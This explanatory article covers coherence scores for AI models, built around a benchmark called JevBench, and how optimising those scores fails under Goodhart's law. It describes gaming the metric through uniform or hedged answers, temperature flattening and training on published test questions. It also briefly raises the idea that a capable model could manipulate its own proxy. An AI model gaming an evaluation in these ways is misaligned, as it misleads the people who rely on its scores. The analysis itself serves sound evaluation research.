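# Gaming coherence scores: what happens when AI systems are optimised for consistency

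## Coherence scores and why optimising them is a problem

A coherence score measures whether an AI model's answers to related questions are consistent with one another, not whether they are right. Researchers compute these scores for language models, forecasting systems and the small models that sort messages and support tickets. Developers can then train a model to raise its score, or keep whichever version scores highest. But a model can become more consistent in several ways that don't improve its judgement, and in some that make it worse.

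### What coherence means

Incoherence is easiest to see in small cases:

- A model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, though the two must add up to 100%.
- A model prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking of the plans fits its choices.
- A model answers yes to "Does the customer want a refund?" and no to "Is the customer asking for their money back?" about the same message.

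Researchers often call the same property "consistency", particularly when they test a single rule, but they use the word loosely. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition. Some studies tested logical rules such as negation and transitivity, others tested whether a model keeps the same moral values across scenarios, and some never defined the word.

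A consistency check calculates how far a model's answers depart from a rule. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, gives the example of a model that reads a customer's message and puts the probability that the customer asks for a refund at 0.80. Asked separately whether the customer does *not* ask for one, the model gives a probability of 0.25. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.05, so the violation, the gap between the answers and the rule, is 0.05. This pair just passes because Feng allows a tolerance of 0.05. JevBench applies fifty rules to models of this kind and averages the results into a composite coherence index from 0 to 100. No such index has become standard, but JevBench is useful to reason with because Feng publishes the details of its weak points along with the scores.

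The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic reason to mind a surplus of 0.05. He called probabilities coherent if they never commit a bettor to a certain loss. Suppose someone treats the model's two numbers as fair prices for two tickets, one paying £1 if the customer asks for a refund and the other paying £1 if not. The pair costs £1.05 and pays £1 whatever the message contains. Software that combines a model's answers can make a cruder error, accepting both a statement and its denial, or neither. When Feng negated questions with a fixed template ("Is it false that..."), the models passed only 7% of the tests on average, and in 87% of the failures they gave the question and its negation probabilities that were both above one half or both below it.

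"Coherence" has another meaning in work on text generation, where a coherent summary is one whose sentences follow on from each other and read well. The two senses have little to do with each other, since a fluent essay can contradict itself and a table of probabilities can be consistent without containing any sentences.

### Coherence and accuracy

Coherence scores are appealing mainly because an evaluator can compute them without knowing the correct answers, which measuring accuracy requires. Software engineering has a precedent for this, called metamorphic testing. Testers often don't know what a program's correct output would be, so they change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and check that it does. As Feng notes, earlier researchers ran consistency checks on chess engines, forecasters and models that judge legal cases, where an evaluator may be unable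 to verify the answers directly. For example, an evaluator can't yet check a forecast for next year against the outcome, but can check whether the forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

Coherence is necessary for sound judgement because the right probabilities obey the laws of probability. Answers that break one of those laws cannot all be right. If the refund pair adds up to 1.05 instead of 1, at least one of the two numbers is off by 0.025 or more, but the check doesn't show which.

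Coherent answers can still be wrong. If a model answers 0.80 and 0.20, swapping the numbers gives a pair that also adds up to 1 but supports the opposite conclusion about the same message. Answering 0.50 to both questions is coherent too. Feng tested this kind of answerer on all of JevBench, spreading its probability evenly over the available answers without using any information about the case. It scored 89.4, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing on those questions.

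A model can also be accurate without being coherent, because Feng's measure of accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates as most probable. If the customer did ask for a refund, a model that answers 0.80 and 0.35 has both answers on the correct side of 0.5, but it still breaks the rule by 0.15. A similar pattern appears among the 14 JevBench models that are decoders, the type of network behind chatbots. Their accuracy ranges only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while their coherence ranges from 64.2 to 83.9. The most accurate, OneJev-4B, came tenth for coherence.

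Developers and buyers want such a model to have sound judgement, which can't be measured directly. Judgement is the *target*, and the coherence score that stands in for it is the *proxy*. A proxy is reasonable as long as it rises and falls with the target, and there is some evidence that coherence does. Paleka and colleagues, whose work Feng cites, found that the consistency of language-model forecasters correlated with their later Brier scores (the average squared gap between the probabilities and what actually happened). Across Feng's 21 models, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy is 0.64, though much of that comes from a few weaker designs that do badly on both. But presumably nobody had yet tuned these models to Feng's benchmark, since Feng was only then publishing it, and the correlation might not hold if they did.

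### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about such correlations came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, many central banks set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without giving its source. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. It is therefore an adage, and it doesn't specify when a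 regularity will collapse or how badly.

The wording most people know came two decades later. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary above is the proxy.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a law similar to Goodhart's, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably did so first. Campbell's law is that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. School tests were among the cases he had in mind. When test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop indicating what pupils have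 learned, and the teaching gets worse too. Similarly, training a model to raise its coherence score can make the model worse as well as making the score less informative.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's remark. In their basic set-up, a "regulator" (anyone who acts on a measurement) cannot see the goal, so they keep whatever scores above some threshold on the metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when that optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric collapse.

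In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. The version with the best coherence score out of twenty probably owes part of its lead to a lucky draw of test questions. If noise and real quality vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it. It is usually mild, because the chosen version is still better than average, though by less than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, by discounting high scores in advance. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, the highest scores are associated with lower quality.

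*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a metric beyond the range in which it was seen to track the goal. Among the 21 real models in JevBench, higher coherence tends to come with higher accuracy, but the even-handed answerer, which ignores the case, has a higher coherence score than any of them, at 89.4. Someone who extended the models' trend to that score would expect an excellent model and get one that guesses. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to an oversimplified relationship learned from a limited range or to a real change of regime at some boundary. The JevBench case looks like a change of regime, since the even-handed answerer gets its score in a way that no working model does. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

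*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Making probabilities add up does not produce good judgement, even though good judgement tends to make them add up. A developer who adds a final step that rescales every answer and its negation to total 1 gets a perfect result on that check, however badly the model reads the message. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbot training. If informative answers tend to be long and the proxy has learned to reward length, selecting by that proxy yields longer answers that are no better.

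*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A vendor that knows buyers compare coherence scores might train its model on the published test questions, so that the model is consistent only on those. Manheim and Garrabrant call the incentive-driven version a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A sufficiently capable model could also manipulate the proxy on its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this because the models it used in 2022 were too weak to do it, but described it as entirely plausible for later systems.

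The four categories often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that they do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. He wrote about central banks, where people changed their behaviour in response to a policy, whereas regressional Goodhart happens even if nobody reacts. One can reasonably doubt that it belongs under the same name, but it is still relevant to coherence scores because developers routinely pick the best of many versions when building a model.

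### How the pressure reaches a score

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or tuning pushes a system towards a higher score. Coherence scores come under this pressure in three ways.

A developer can train a model on the score, adjusting its internal settings in whatever direction raises it. This is the strongest kind of pressure, and people already apply it. Novikova and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned models for consistency with a specially written training objective, or by having them imitate more consistent models. Ordinary training fits each answer to its own label and does nothing to make the answers to related questions consistent with each other, so Feng recommends training for consistency on transformed questions, provided that developers exclude the benchmark's own cases.

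A developer can also use the score to choose the best-performing saved version of a model, or the best prompt or settings, though this selection is limited to the options that already exist. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects, but the causal effect requires someone to change the system.

The remaining way to raise a score is to change how it is reported, which leaves the model unchanged. Whoever publishes a score decides how large a violation still counts as a pass (the tolerance), how much weight each rule gets and which tests to include. When Feng loosened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.2, a model called Verdict rose 15 places in a field of 21. A model can also score higher by skipping tests it would fail, so Feng withholds the overall score if a model leaves more than 5% of the tests for any rule unanswered.

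A vendor who trains on the published questions is cheating, but a coherence score can also drift away from what it is meant to measure without anyone intending it. Suppose a team adjusts its model's temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and keeps whichever value gives the best coherence score. Flattening doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same, but enough flattening moves the coherence score towards 89.4, the score of the answerer that ignores the case. The team can therefore end up with vaguer probabilities without wanting them. Training can cause the same kind of drift, and much more of it, because it reinforces any change that raises the reward, including changes its designers never thought of.

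The remedy depends on intent. Keeping the test questions secret hampers a vendor who would otherwise train on them, but it does not address the team with the temperature setting, whose score would rise on secret questions too. A measurement tied to the correct answers, such as the Brier score, exposes that drift because it gets worse once the flattening goes past the point of good calibration.

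## How a composite coherence score is computed

JevBench combines the results of 1,200 small metamorphic tests into one number. Decision theorists measure incoherence in other ways, for example by how much money a bettor could be certain of winning from the model. Some of their measures, unlike JevBench, come with theorems about what a perfect score means.

### One test

The models in JevBench read a short text, such as a customer's email or the log of an IT incident, and answer questions about it. A question can ask for a yes or no, one of several named options, or a level on an ordered scale, and the model returns a probability for each possible answer. Feng had a language model write 240 of these texts from planned facts, 20 in each of 12 domains, and had a second model check that the texts conveyed those facts. During a test the text stays the same and only the question changes. Feng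 fixed every question in advance, so all models answer the same ones.

Each test takes the answers to a source question and to one or more transformed questions, and compares them with a rule. The violation depends on the kind of rule, and Feng gives an example of each:

- Some rules require two sets of probabilities to match. Asked which team should own a request, a model gives billing 0.70, engineering 0.20 and retention 0.10. When the same options appear in reverse order under the neutral labels x, y and z, it gives them 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. The violation is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08, which is the amount of probability that moved between options.
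- Other rules are equations, like the one for the refund question and its negation. The violation is the gap between the two sides, |0.80 + 0.25 − 1| = 0.05.
- The remaining rules are inequalities. A model puts the probability that a feature is failing at 0.60, the probability that the customer changed their configuration at 0.70, and the probability of both at 0.66. Two things can't be more likely together than either is alone, so the violation is the excess over the smaller number, 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. Any joint probability of 0.60 or less would have had a violation of zero.

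At JevBench's tolerance of 0.05, the reordered options and the joint question fail, unlike the refund pair.

Some checks make several comparisons at once. One check, for an urgency scale with four levels, uses the questions "Is the level 1 or higher?", "Is it 2 or higher?" and so on, and compares each answer with the probabilities the model gave to the individual levels. The violation is the largest gap, so one bad answer fails the whole check. This check is the hardest of the fifty, with an average pass rate of 1%.

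### From 1,200 tests to one score

A model's score on a check is the percentage of that check's 24 tests that it passes. (A longer version of JevBench has 240 tests per check and ranks the models almost identically.) Feng sorts the 50 checks into five dimensions, averages the checks within each dimension, and then averages the five results. Because the dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of checks, a check in a small dimension can carry much more weight than one in a large dimension.

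| Dimension | Checks | What should hold | Mean score of the 21 models | Weight of one check in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 15 | Rewording a question or reordering its options leaves the answer the same | 74.0 | 1.3% |
| Batch independence | 5 | The other questions in a request make no difference | 97.1 | 4.0% |
| Probability measure | 17 | Probabilities add up across negated, merged and split questions | 36.8 | 1.2% |
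| Logical order | 10 | A stronger claim is never more probable than a weaker one | 75.1 | 2.0% |
| Choice set | 3 | Adding or removing an option leaves the relative odds of the others the same | 75.5 | 6.7% |

The model Von 1.3, for example, scores 83.1, 100, 16.4, 80.0 and 100 on the five dimensions, in the order of the table. The mean of these scores is 75.9, which ranks Von eighth of 21, although it fails about five in six of the tests of whether its probabilities add up.

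The 21 overall scores range from 56.5 to 83.9, with a median of 72.2. Open-Jev-9B has the highest score, with a 95% interval of 82.5 to 85.2, which Feng estimated by resampling the cases. The intervals of the next six models overlap, so their order is less certain.

Every model scores lowest on probability measure, and none scores above 52.5 on it. In contrast, 19 of the 21 models pass every batch independence test. The other two don't process the questions in a request separately. Bespoke-Nimble-9B, one of the two, processes the full list of questions whenever it answers any of them, and in the worst case reordering the list shifted an answer by more than 0.9.

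A pass rate treats a violation of 0.06 the same as one of 0.90. Feng therefore also offers a graded score, based on how far each violation exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. The score divides this excess by 0.95 so that it runs from 0 to 1, averages it over the tests and subtracts the average from 1. If the three violations above (0.08, 0.05 and 0.06) came from three tests of the same check, the pass rate would be 33% and the graded score 98.6%. The graded score is better at separating small errors from large ones, but it gives a model with many small errors a nearly perfect score.

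### A bettor's guaranteed profit

Feng chose fifty rules and tested them one at a time. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) starts from a general standard of rationality and tests whether the model's answers, taken together, meet it. For probabilities, Andrews uses de Finetti's standard, which requires that betting according to them never guarantees a loss.

As before, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor can buy or sell tickets in any mix, up to a total of one ticket. If the bettor holds an amount b (negative if selling) of a ticket with price p, the profit is b × (1 − p) if the event happens and −b × p if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the mix with the highest profit in its worst outcome, and that profit is the *sure-loss magnitude*. It is zero if the answers are coherent, since the bettor can decline to bet, and positive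 if they aren't.

For example, the refund pair has P(A) = 0.80 and P(not A) = 0.25, so the two tickets together are overpriced. The bettor sells half of each and collects 0.40 + 0.125 = 0.525. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.025 per unit staked. Selling more of one ticket and less of the other would raise the profit in one outcome and lower it in the other, so 0.025 is the most anyone can guarantee. JevBench passes this pair because the error is within its tolerance, but the sure-loss measure gives it a small penalty.

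Finding the best mix is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But the program grows with the number of distinct outcomes, and ten logically unrelated events already have 1,024 possible combinations. Evaluators therefore have to use fairly small families of related questions. They also have to know how the events are logically related, which is easy if they construct the events themselves.

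### What "if and only if" adds

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids a sure loss if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them. This is a *representation theorem*, a theorem that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some well-defined objective or set of beliefs could explain it.

An ordinary consistency check can show that a set of answers is incoherent, but passing the check doesn't show that the set is coherent, because the answers may break a rule that wasn't tested. Suppose exactly one of three teams must own a request, and a model answers 0.40 to each of "Is it billing?", "Is it engineering?" and "Is it retention?", and 0.60 to the negation of each. An evaluator who checks only negations would give this model full marks, although the three probabilities for the teams add up to 1.20. The linear program detects the problem, because a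 bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each team collects 0.40 and pays out only 0.33, whichever team owns the request.

The other half of the theorem guarantees that if the sure-loss magnitude is zero, some probability distribution fits every answer. No further test of the same answers could then show the model to be incoherent.

That guarantee covers only those answers, so one more question about the same message could still produce a contradiction. The theorem also doesn't restrict which distribution fits. Andrews suggests using these measures to evaluate models and as penalties in training, but warns against using them as a standalone objective.

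### Choices under a budget

A model that recommends purchases or allocates money can be inconsistent without stating any probabilities. Andrews tests for this with a method from consumer theory, in which the model repeatedly divides a budget among goods as their prices change.

Suppose a model has £10 to spend on apples and loaves. When apples cost £1 and loaves £2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost £2 and loaves £1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time it could have bought the other basket for £8. The first purchase therefore suggests that it prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite. No stable preference explains both choices, assuming the model would rather have more than less.

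The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* rules out such reversals, including those that run through a chain of choices. According to Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them. The theorem is the counterpart, for spending, of de Finetti's theorem for probabilities.

The *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (CCEI) measures how far a set of choices is from being consistent. The evaluator counts a rejected basket only if it would have cost less than a certain fraction of what the model spent, and finds the highest fraction at which no contradictions remain. In the example, the rejected baskets cost 80% of the budget, so a cutoff of 80% removes the contradiction and any higher cutoff leaves it in place. The CCEI is therefore 0.80. Fully consistent choices have a CCEI of 1. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives the usual monetary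 interpretation, that someone with an index of 0.80 wastes up to 20% of each budget through inconsistent choices.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the CCEI has become the most common measure of this kind, but the index can equal 1 even when a model's choices break the axiom. This can happen when a rejected basket costs exactly what the model spent, because the slightest allowance makes the evaluator ignore that basket. Andrews proves that an evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. Exact ties then have zero probability, provided that the model spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on the current prices and income.

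High scores also depend on how hard the test is. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 across four kinds of budget decision, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects tests with more goods to be more demanding.

It is also unclear how well the theory transfers to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while a language model's choices vary with the prompt. Andrews would give the model a fixed role, such as a household buying groceries, and test consistency only within that role. He would count it as a violation if the model chose differently when the evaluator only reworded the problem.

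A model could pass both tests and still ignore its own probabilities when it spends money. Andrews therefore adds a test by Echenique and Saito, in which the model divides a budget among securities that each pay out in one state of the world. The model passes if and only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function (one that excludes risk-seeking) can explain all its allocations. Andrews knew of no such test having been run on language models. The standard may be too strict, since it rules out preferring known odds to unknown ones, a preference some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

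### Distance to the nearest coherent answers

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, score incoherence as the distance between the model's answers and the closest coherent set of probabilities. For the refund pair, the closest coherent answers by squared distance are 0.775 and 0.225.

This measure also provides a correction. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues showing that, with a suitable distance, the corrected forecast gets a better accuracy score than the original whatever happens. In the refund case, if the customer did want a refund, the squared errors of the two answers add up to 0.1025 before the correction and 0.10125 after it. If the customer didn't, they add up to 1.2025 before and 1.20125 after. The correction lowers the total by only 0.00125 either way. Being right rather than wrong about the refund lowers it by 1.1,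 almost 900 times as much.

The result depends on the choice of distance. With squared distance, every pair of answers that adds up to 1.05 gets the same penalty. Hess and Levine also consider a distance based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. With this distance, answering 0.98 and 0.07 is about six times as incoherent as answering 0.50 and 0.55. This seems reasonable for rare events, where a few percentage points can multiply the estimated risk, but the laws of probability don't determine which distance to use.

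### Counting transitive triples

When a model compares options in pairs, an evaluator can check every set of three options and count how often the choices fit a ranking. A *cycle* (A over B, B over C, C over A) counts as a failure. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports failure rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged long answers to questions.

These rates look low partly because even random choices usually don't form a cycle. Three pairwise choices have eight possible combinations, and only two are cycles, so a judge that flips a coin produces transitive triples 75% of the time. A score of 85% is therefore only 10 percentage points above chance.

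*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a decision model called JEV on every pair among 80 responses, which gives 82,160 triples. Of these, 639 were cycles, so 99.2% were transitive. The paper also reports a Kendall's coefficient of consistence of 0.97, which compares the number of cycles with the maximum possible (21,320 for 80 items).

Transitivity has several definitions when choices are probabilistic. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least half the time. The strong version requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. JEV met the weak version in 98.4% of the cases tested and the strong one in 80.2%.

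*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compares weak transitivity with a "mixture" model, in which the chooser picks a complete ranking at random each time and answers from it. A chooser who picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 55% satisfies weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce those percentages. Across 300 combinations of Llama model, set of gambles and question format, the paper reports substantial evidence against the mixture model in ten cases and against weak transitivity in one.

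Researchers also differ in how they measure transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used seven moral principles, which form 35 triples, and counted a set of choices as transitive only if every triple passed. By that standard, JEV would fail because it has 639 cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored only triples in which the first two comparisons implied an answer to the third. A percentage of transitive triples therefore means little without the definition used and a list of the excluded triples.

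### What the single number hides

Anyone who combines such measures into one index has to decide which checks to include, how much error to allow and how much weight to give each check. Readers who see only the total can't tell how much these decisions affected it.

The choice of checks affects the score even within a single law. The models pass only 7% of the negation tests that use a fixed template, but 42% of those that use naturally worded opposites. Other checks are too easy to be informative. One sets a lower limit on the probability that several statements are all true, but in 84% of its tests that limit is zero or less, so no answer could fail. The models average 98.6% on this check, which Feng acknowledges is weak evidence about their logic.

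A check can also rest on a disputable rule. Some of JevBench's checks compare a multiple-choice answer with a separate yes/no question about one of the options, which assumes that the right answer is on the list. A model that allows for an unlisted answer could fail these checks without being incoherent. Feng tested this explanation and found that it couldn't account for 92% of the failures on one such check. On another, which replaces an option with "none of the other options", it could account for more than half.

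The tolerance strongly affects the scores. The 21 models average 41.4 with a tolerance of 0.001, 71.7 with 0.05 and 87.2 with 0.2. Their order is fairly stable between 0.03 and 0.1, where no model moves more than four places, but at 0.15 a different model takes first place. Very small tolerances favour models whose design guarantees that they satisfy certain rules exactly. One of these, CLM, rises 14 places at 0.001.

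Tolerated errors can also add up. Feng left out the rule that separate yes/no answers about each option should sum to 1, because it follows from another check, which compares each answer with that option's probability in the multiple-choice question. But the rule follows exactly only if that check allows no error. If a question has four options and each yes/no answer is 0.05 too high, the model passes the check even though its answers sum to 1.20. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each option would be certain to gain 0.05 per unit staked.

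Each of the three choice-set checks has more than five times the weight of a check on whether probabilities add up. Batch independence makes up a fifth of the total, and 19 of the 21 models get the same 20 points from it, so the differences among those 19 come entirely from the other four dimensions. If all fifty checks counted equally, Von's score would fall from 75.9 to about 62.5.

An evaluator who pools all the results still assigns weights, though less visibly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of a model's decisions that satisfy four axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In a pooled share, each axiom counts in proportion to the number of questions that test it, so adding questions about an axiom that a model already satisfies would raise the model's score.

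## Answers that score well while ignoring the question

The easiest way for a model to be consistent is to give answers that carry no information. A model can answer 50% to every yes/no question without reading it, and it will never contradict itself when someone rewords or negates the question. Few developers would build such a model on purpose, but tuning can move a real model part of the way towards it, and some trained models have ended up giving the same answer in nearly every case.

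### Why equal probabilities score 89.4

An uninformative answerer, which Feng calls the "uniform model", outscored every real model on JevBench. It assigns a probability of 1/2 each to yes and no, and 1/4 to each option of a four-option question or each level of a four-level scale.

The uniform model scores 100 in four of the five dimensions:

- **Representation:** a reworded or reordered question still has four options, so each still gets 1/4.
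- **Batch independence:** the uniform model ignores the other questions in the request, so they can't affect its answers.
- **Logical order:** "The customer wants more than £10 back" and "The customer wants more than £1,000 back" both get 1/2. The rule only forbids the stronger claim from being more probable, so a tie passes.
- **Choice set:** if one of four options disappears, the other three get 1/3 each, and their relative odds stay the same.

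The fifth dimension, probability measure, is harder because many of its rules specify how much an answer should change when the question changes. The uniform model's answers depend only on the number of options, which is enough to pass eight of the seventeen checks.

| What the check does | Checks | Required answer | Uniform answer | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negates a yes/no question | 3 | The two add up to 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 0 |
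| Asks about "A and B" and "A or B" | 1 | Same total as A plus B | 1/2 + 1/2 | 0 |
| Asks two yes/no questions as one four-way question | 1 | 1/2 for each yes | 1/4 + 1/4 | 0 |
| Replaces an option with "none of the other options" | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Groups four options or levels into two pairs | 2 | 1/2 for each pair | 1/2 | 0 |
| Merges two of four options | 1 | 1/2 for the merged option | 1/3 | 0.17 |
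| Splits or duplicates an option, or adds a top level | 4 | The two parts add up to 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.15 |
| Compares a yes/no question with a multiple-choice or scale answer | 4 | For example, 1/4 for "Is it billing?" | 1/2 | 0.25 |

The uniform model fails the merging check. Suppose billing, engineering, retention and legal each have 1/4, and the evaluator merges the first two. The merged option should get 1/2 and the others should keep 1/4, but the uniform model gives 1/3 to each of the three remaining options. The violation is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12) = 1/6, which is more than three times the tolerance.

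The uniform model passes eight of seventeen checks in its one weak dimension, a score of 47.1%, which is still better than 14 of the 21 real models. It scores 100% in the other four dimensions, so its mean is (4 × 100 + 47.1) / 5 = 89.4.

Some of these passes depend on how Feng built the tests. The uniform model passes the two grouping checks because four outcomes divide into two equal pairs. If a test grouped three options together and left the fourth alone, the groups should get 3/4 and 1/4, and the uniform model's 1/2 for each would be off by 0.25. But the uniform model's lead doesn't depend on how JevBench weights its dimensions. If all fifty checks counted equally, it would score 82 and the best real model about 75.

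A stricter tolerance doesn't help either. The uniform model satisfies 41 of the 50 rules exactly and misses the other nine by at least 0.15, so it scores 89.4 at every tolerance Feng tried from 0.001 to 0.1. Looser tolerances raise the score to 94.1 at 0.15 and 95.3 at 0.2.

The uniform model is easy to detect from its accuracy, which is 39.8% over the 1,938 questions. Feng gives a fraction of a point when several answers tie for the highest probability, so the uniform model earns 1/2 on each of the 1,152 yes/no questions, 1/4 on each of the 770 questions with four answers and 1/5 on each of the 16 with five.

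A model can also ignore the case and still get a low coherence score. Feng tested one that draws random probabilities for each new combination of text and question. It was 39.6% accurate, almost the same as the uniform model, but scored only 34.5 for coherence. The uniform model scored 55 points higher only because it guesses the same way every time.

### A better uninformative answerer

A bettor could still make money from the uniform model. It assigns 0.50 to each of "Is it billing?", "Is it engineering?", "Is it retention?" and "Is it legal?", although only one of them can be true. If the bettor sells a quarter of a ticket on each, they collect 0.50 and pay out 0.25, so the sure-loss measure would detect the incoherence.

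A more careful uninformative answerer would avoid this. Suppose it has learned that 40% of all requests belong to billing, 30% to engineering, 20% to retention and 10% to legal, and it answers every question from those figures without using the message. It still has to understand the question, because it gives 0.40 to "Is it billing?", 0.60 to "Is it not billing?" and 0.70 to "Is it billing or engineering?"

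Suppose a model gives every message the same probabilities, including 40% for billing. A single probability distribution fits all its answers, so by de Finetti's theorem its sure-loss magnitude is zero. In principle it could also pass all fifty JevBench checks. If its figures are right, it is well calibrated too, since 40% of the requests it rates as 40% likely to be billing belong to billing. But software that acted on its most probable answer would send every customer to billing. Adding more checks can catch the uniform model, but checks that only compare answers about the same message can't catch this one.

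### Hedging towards 50%

A real model can get some of the same benefit by hedging, or moving its probabilities towards 0.5. Suppose a model answers 0.90 to a question and 0.25 to its negation. The two add up to 1.15, so the violation is 0.15 and the pair fails. If the developer moves both answers two thirds of the way to 0.5, they become 0.633 and 0.417, which add up to 1.05. The pair now just passes, although the model understands the message no better than before.

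The trick works because the violation shrinks in proportion to the answers' distance from 0.5. Cutting that distance to a third cuts the violation from 0.15 to 0.05.

Hedging can make the answers better or worse, depending on how reliable they were. If the event in the first question is true, the squared error on that question rises from 0.01 to about 0.13. If it is false, the error falls from 0.81 to about 0.40. Hedging can therefore help an overconfident model. For answers of 0.90, it lowers the average squared error if fewer than about 77% of those events are true, and raises it if more are.

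Raising the temperature hedges all of a model's answers at once. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 5, the answers of 0.90 and 0.25 still narrowly fail the check. At T = 6, they become 0.59 and 0.45 and pass.

Developers have good reasons to adjust the temperature, and several JevBench models, including Jebadiah 9B and decider-4b, come with their own settings. Excessive flattening can be detected by a poor Brier score. In Feng's tests, the uniform model scored 0.602, worse than any real model (0.145 to 0.541).

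Flattening can also make a model fail checks it used to pass. A model that gives 0.70 and 0.20 to two options and 0.90 to the merged option satisfies the merging rule exactly. With enough flattening, its answers become nearly uniform and the violation approaches the uniform model's 1/6. So the coherence score may not rise steadily with temperature.

Hedging doesn't seem to explain the 21 real models' coherence scores. The more coherent models tend to have lower Brier scores (rank correlation −0.69), whereas hedging more than calibration requires would have raised their Brier scores.

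### One answer for every case

A model that always answers yes with certainty fails a negation check, because it assigns a probability of 1 to both a statement and its negation, and the two should sum to 1, not 2. But any constant answer gets a perfect score on a test that only measures whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes.

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, found a model that scored well while ignoring the question. They tested language models on tasks that compare two sentences, and measured how often the answer stayed the same after a change that didn't affect the meaning. One change swapped the order of the two labelled sentences, and the other replaced the colon in each label with brackets.

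In one task the models had to decide whether the two sentences were equivalent. Electra-small answered "equivalent" every time, so it was 100% consistent on both tests. It was 68.4% accurate because 68.4% of the pairs were equivalent. Of the nine models tested, it had the highest consistency and the lowest accuracy. The larger Electra model was 87.7% accurate but kept its answer for only 92.6% of the swapped pairs.

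Nobody had trained Electra-small to be consistent. Jang and colleagues described it as poorly trained on this task and warned that high consistency isn't trustworthy when accuracy is very low. But a developer who chose among the nine models by consistency alone would have picked Electra-small.

Electra-small showed a weaker version of the same pattern on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. It was 55.4% accurate and kept 86.6% of its answers after the swap, while the larger model was 82.2% accurate and kept only 59.2%. A strong preference for one answer could explain this.

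### Training a judge to agree with itself

In a more recent experiment, researchers did train for consistency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether a chatbot's response breaks any of a set of rules. It uses 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave.

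A judge can check a response against all the rules at once or against each rule in a separate request. If it finds that the response breaks one rule, it should also find that the response violates the full set. The six judges that Liao and colleagues tested often failed to do this, mostly because they were more lenient when given all the rules together. Their verdicts were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

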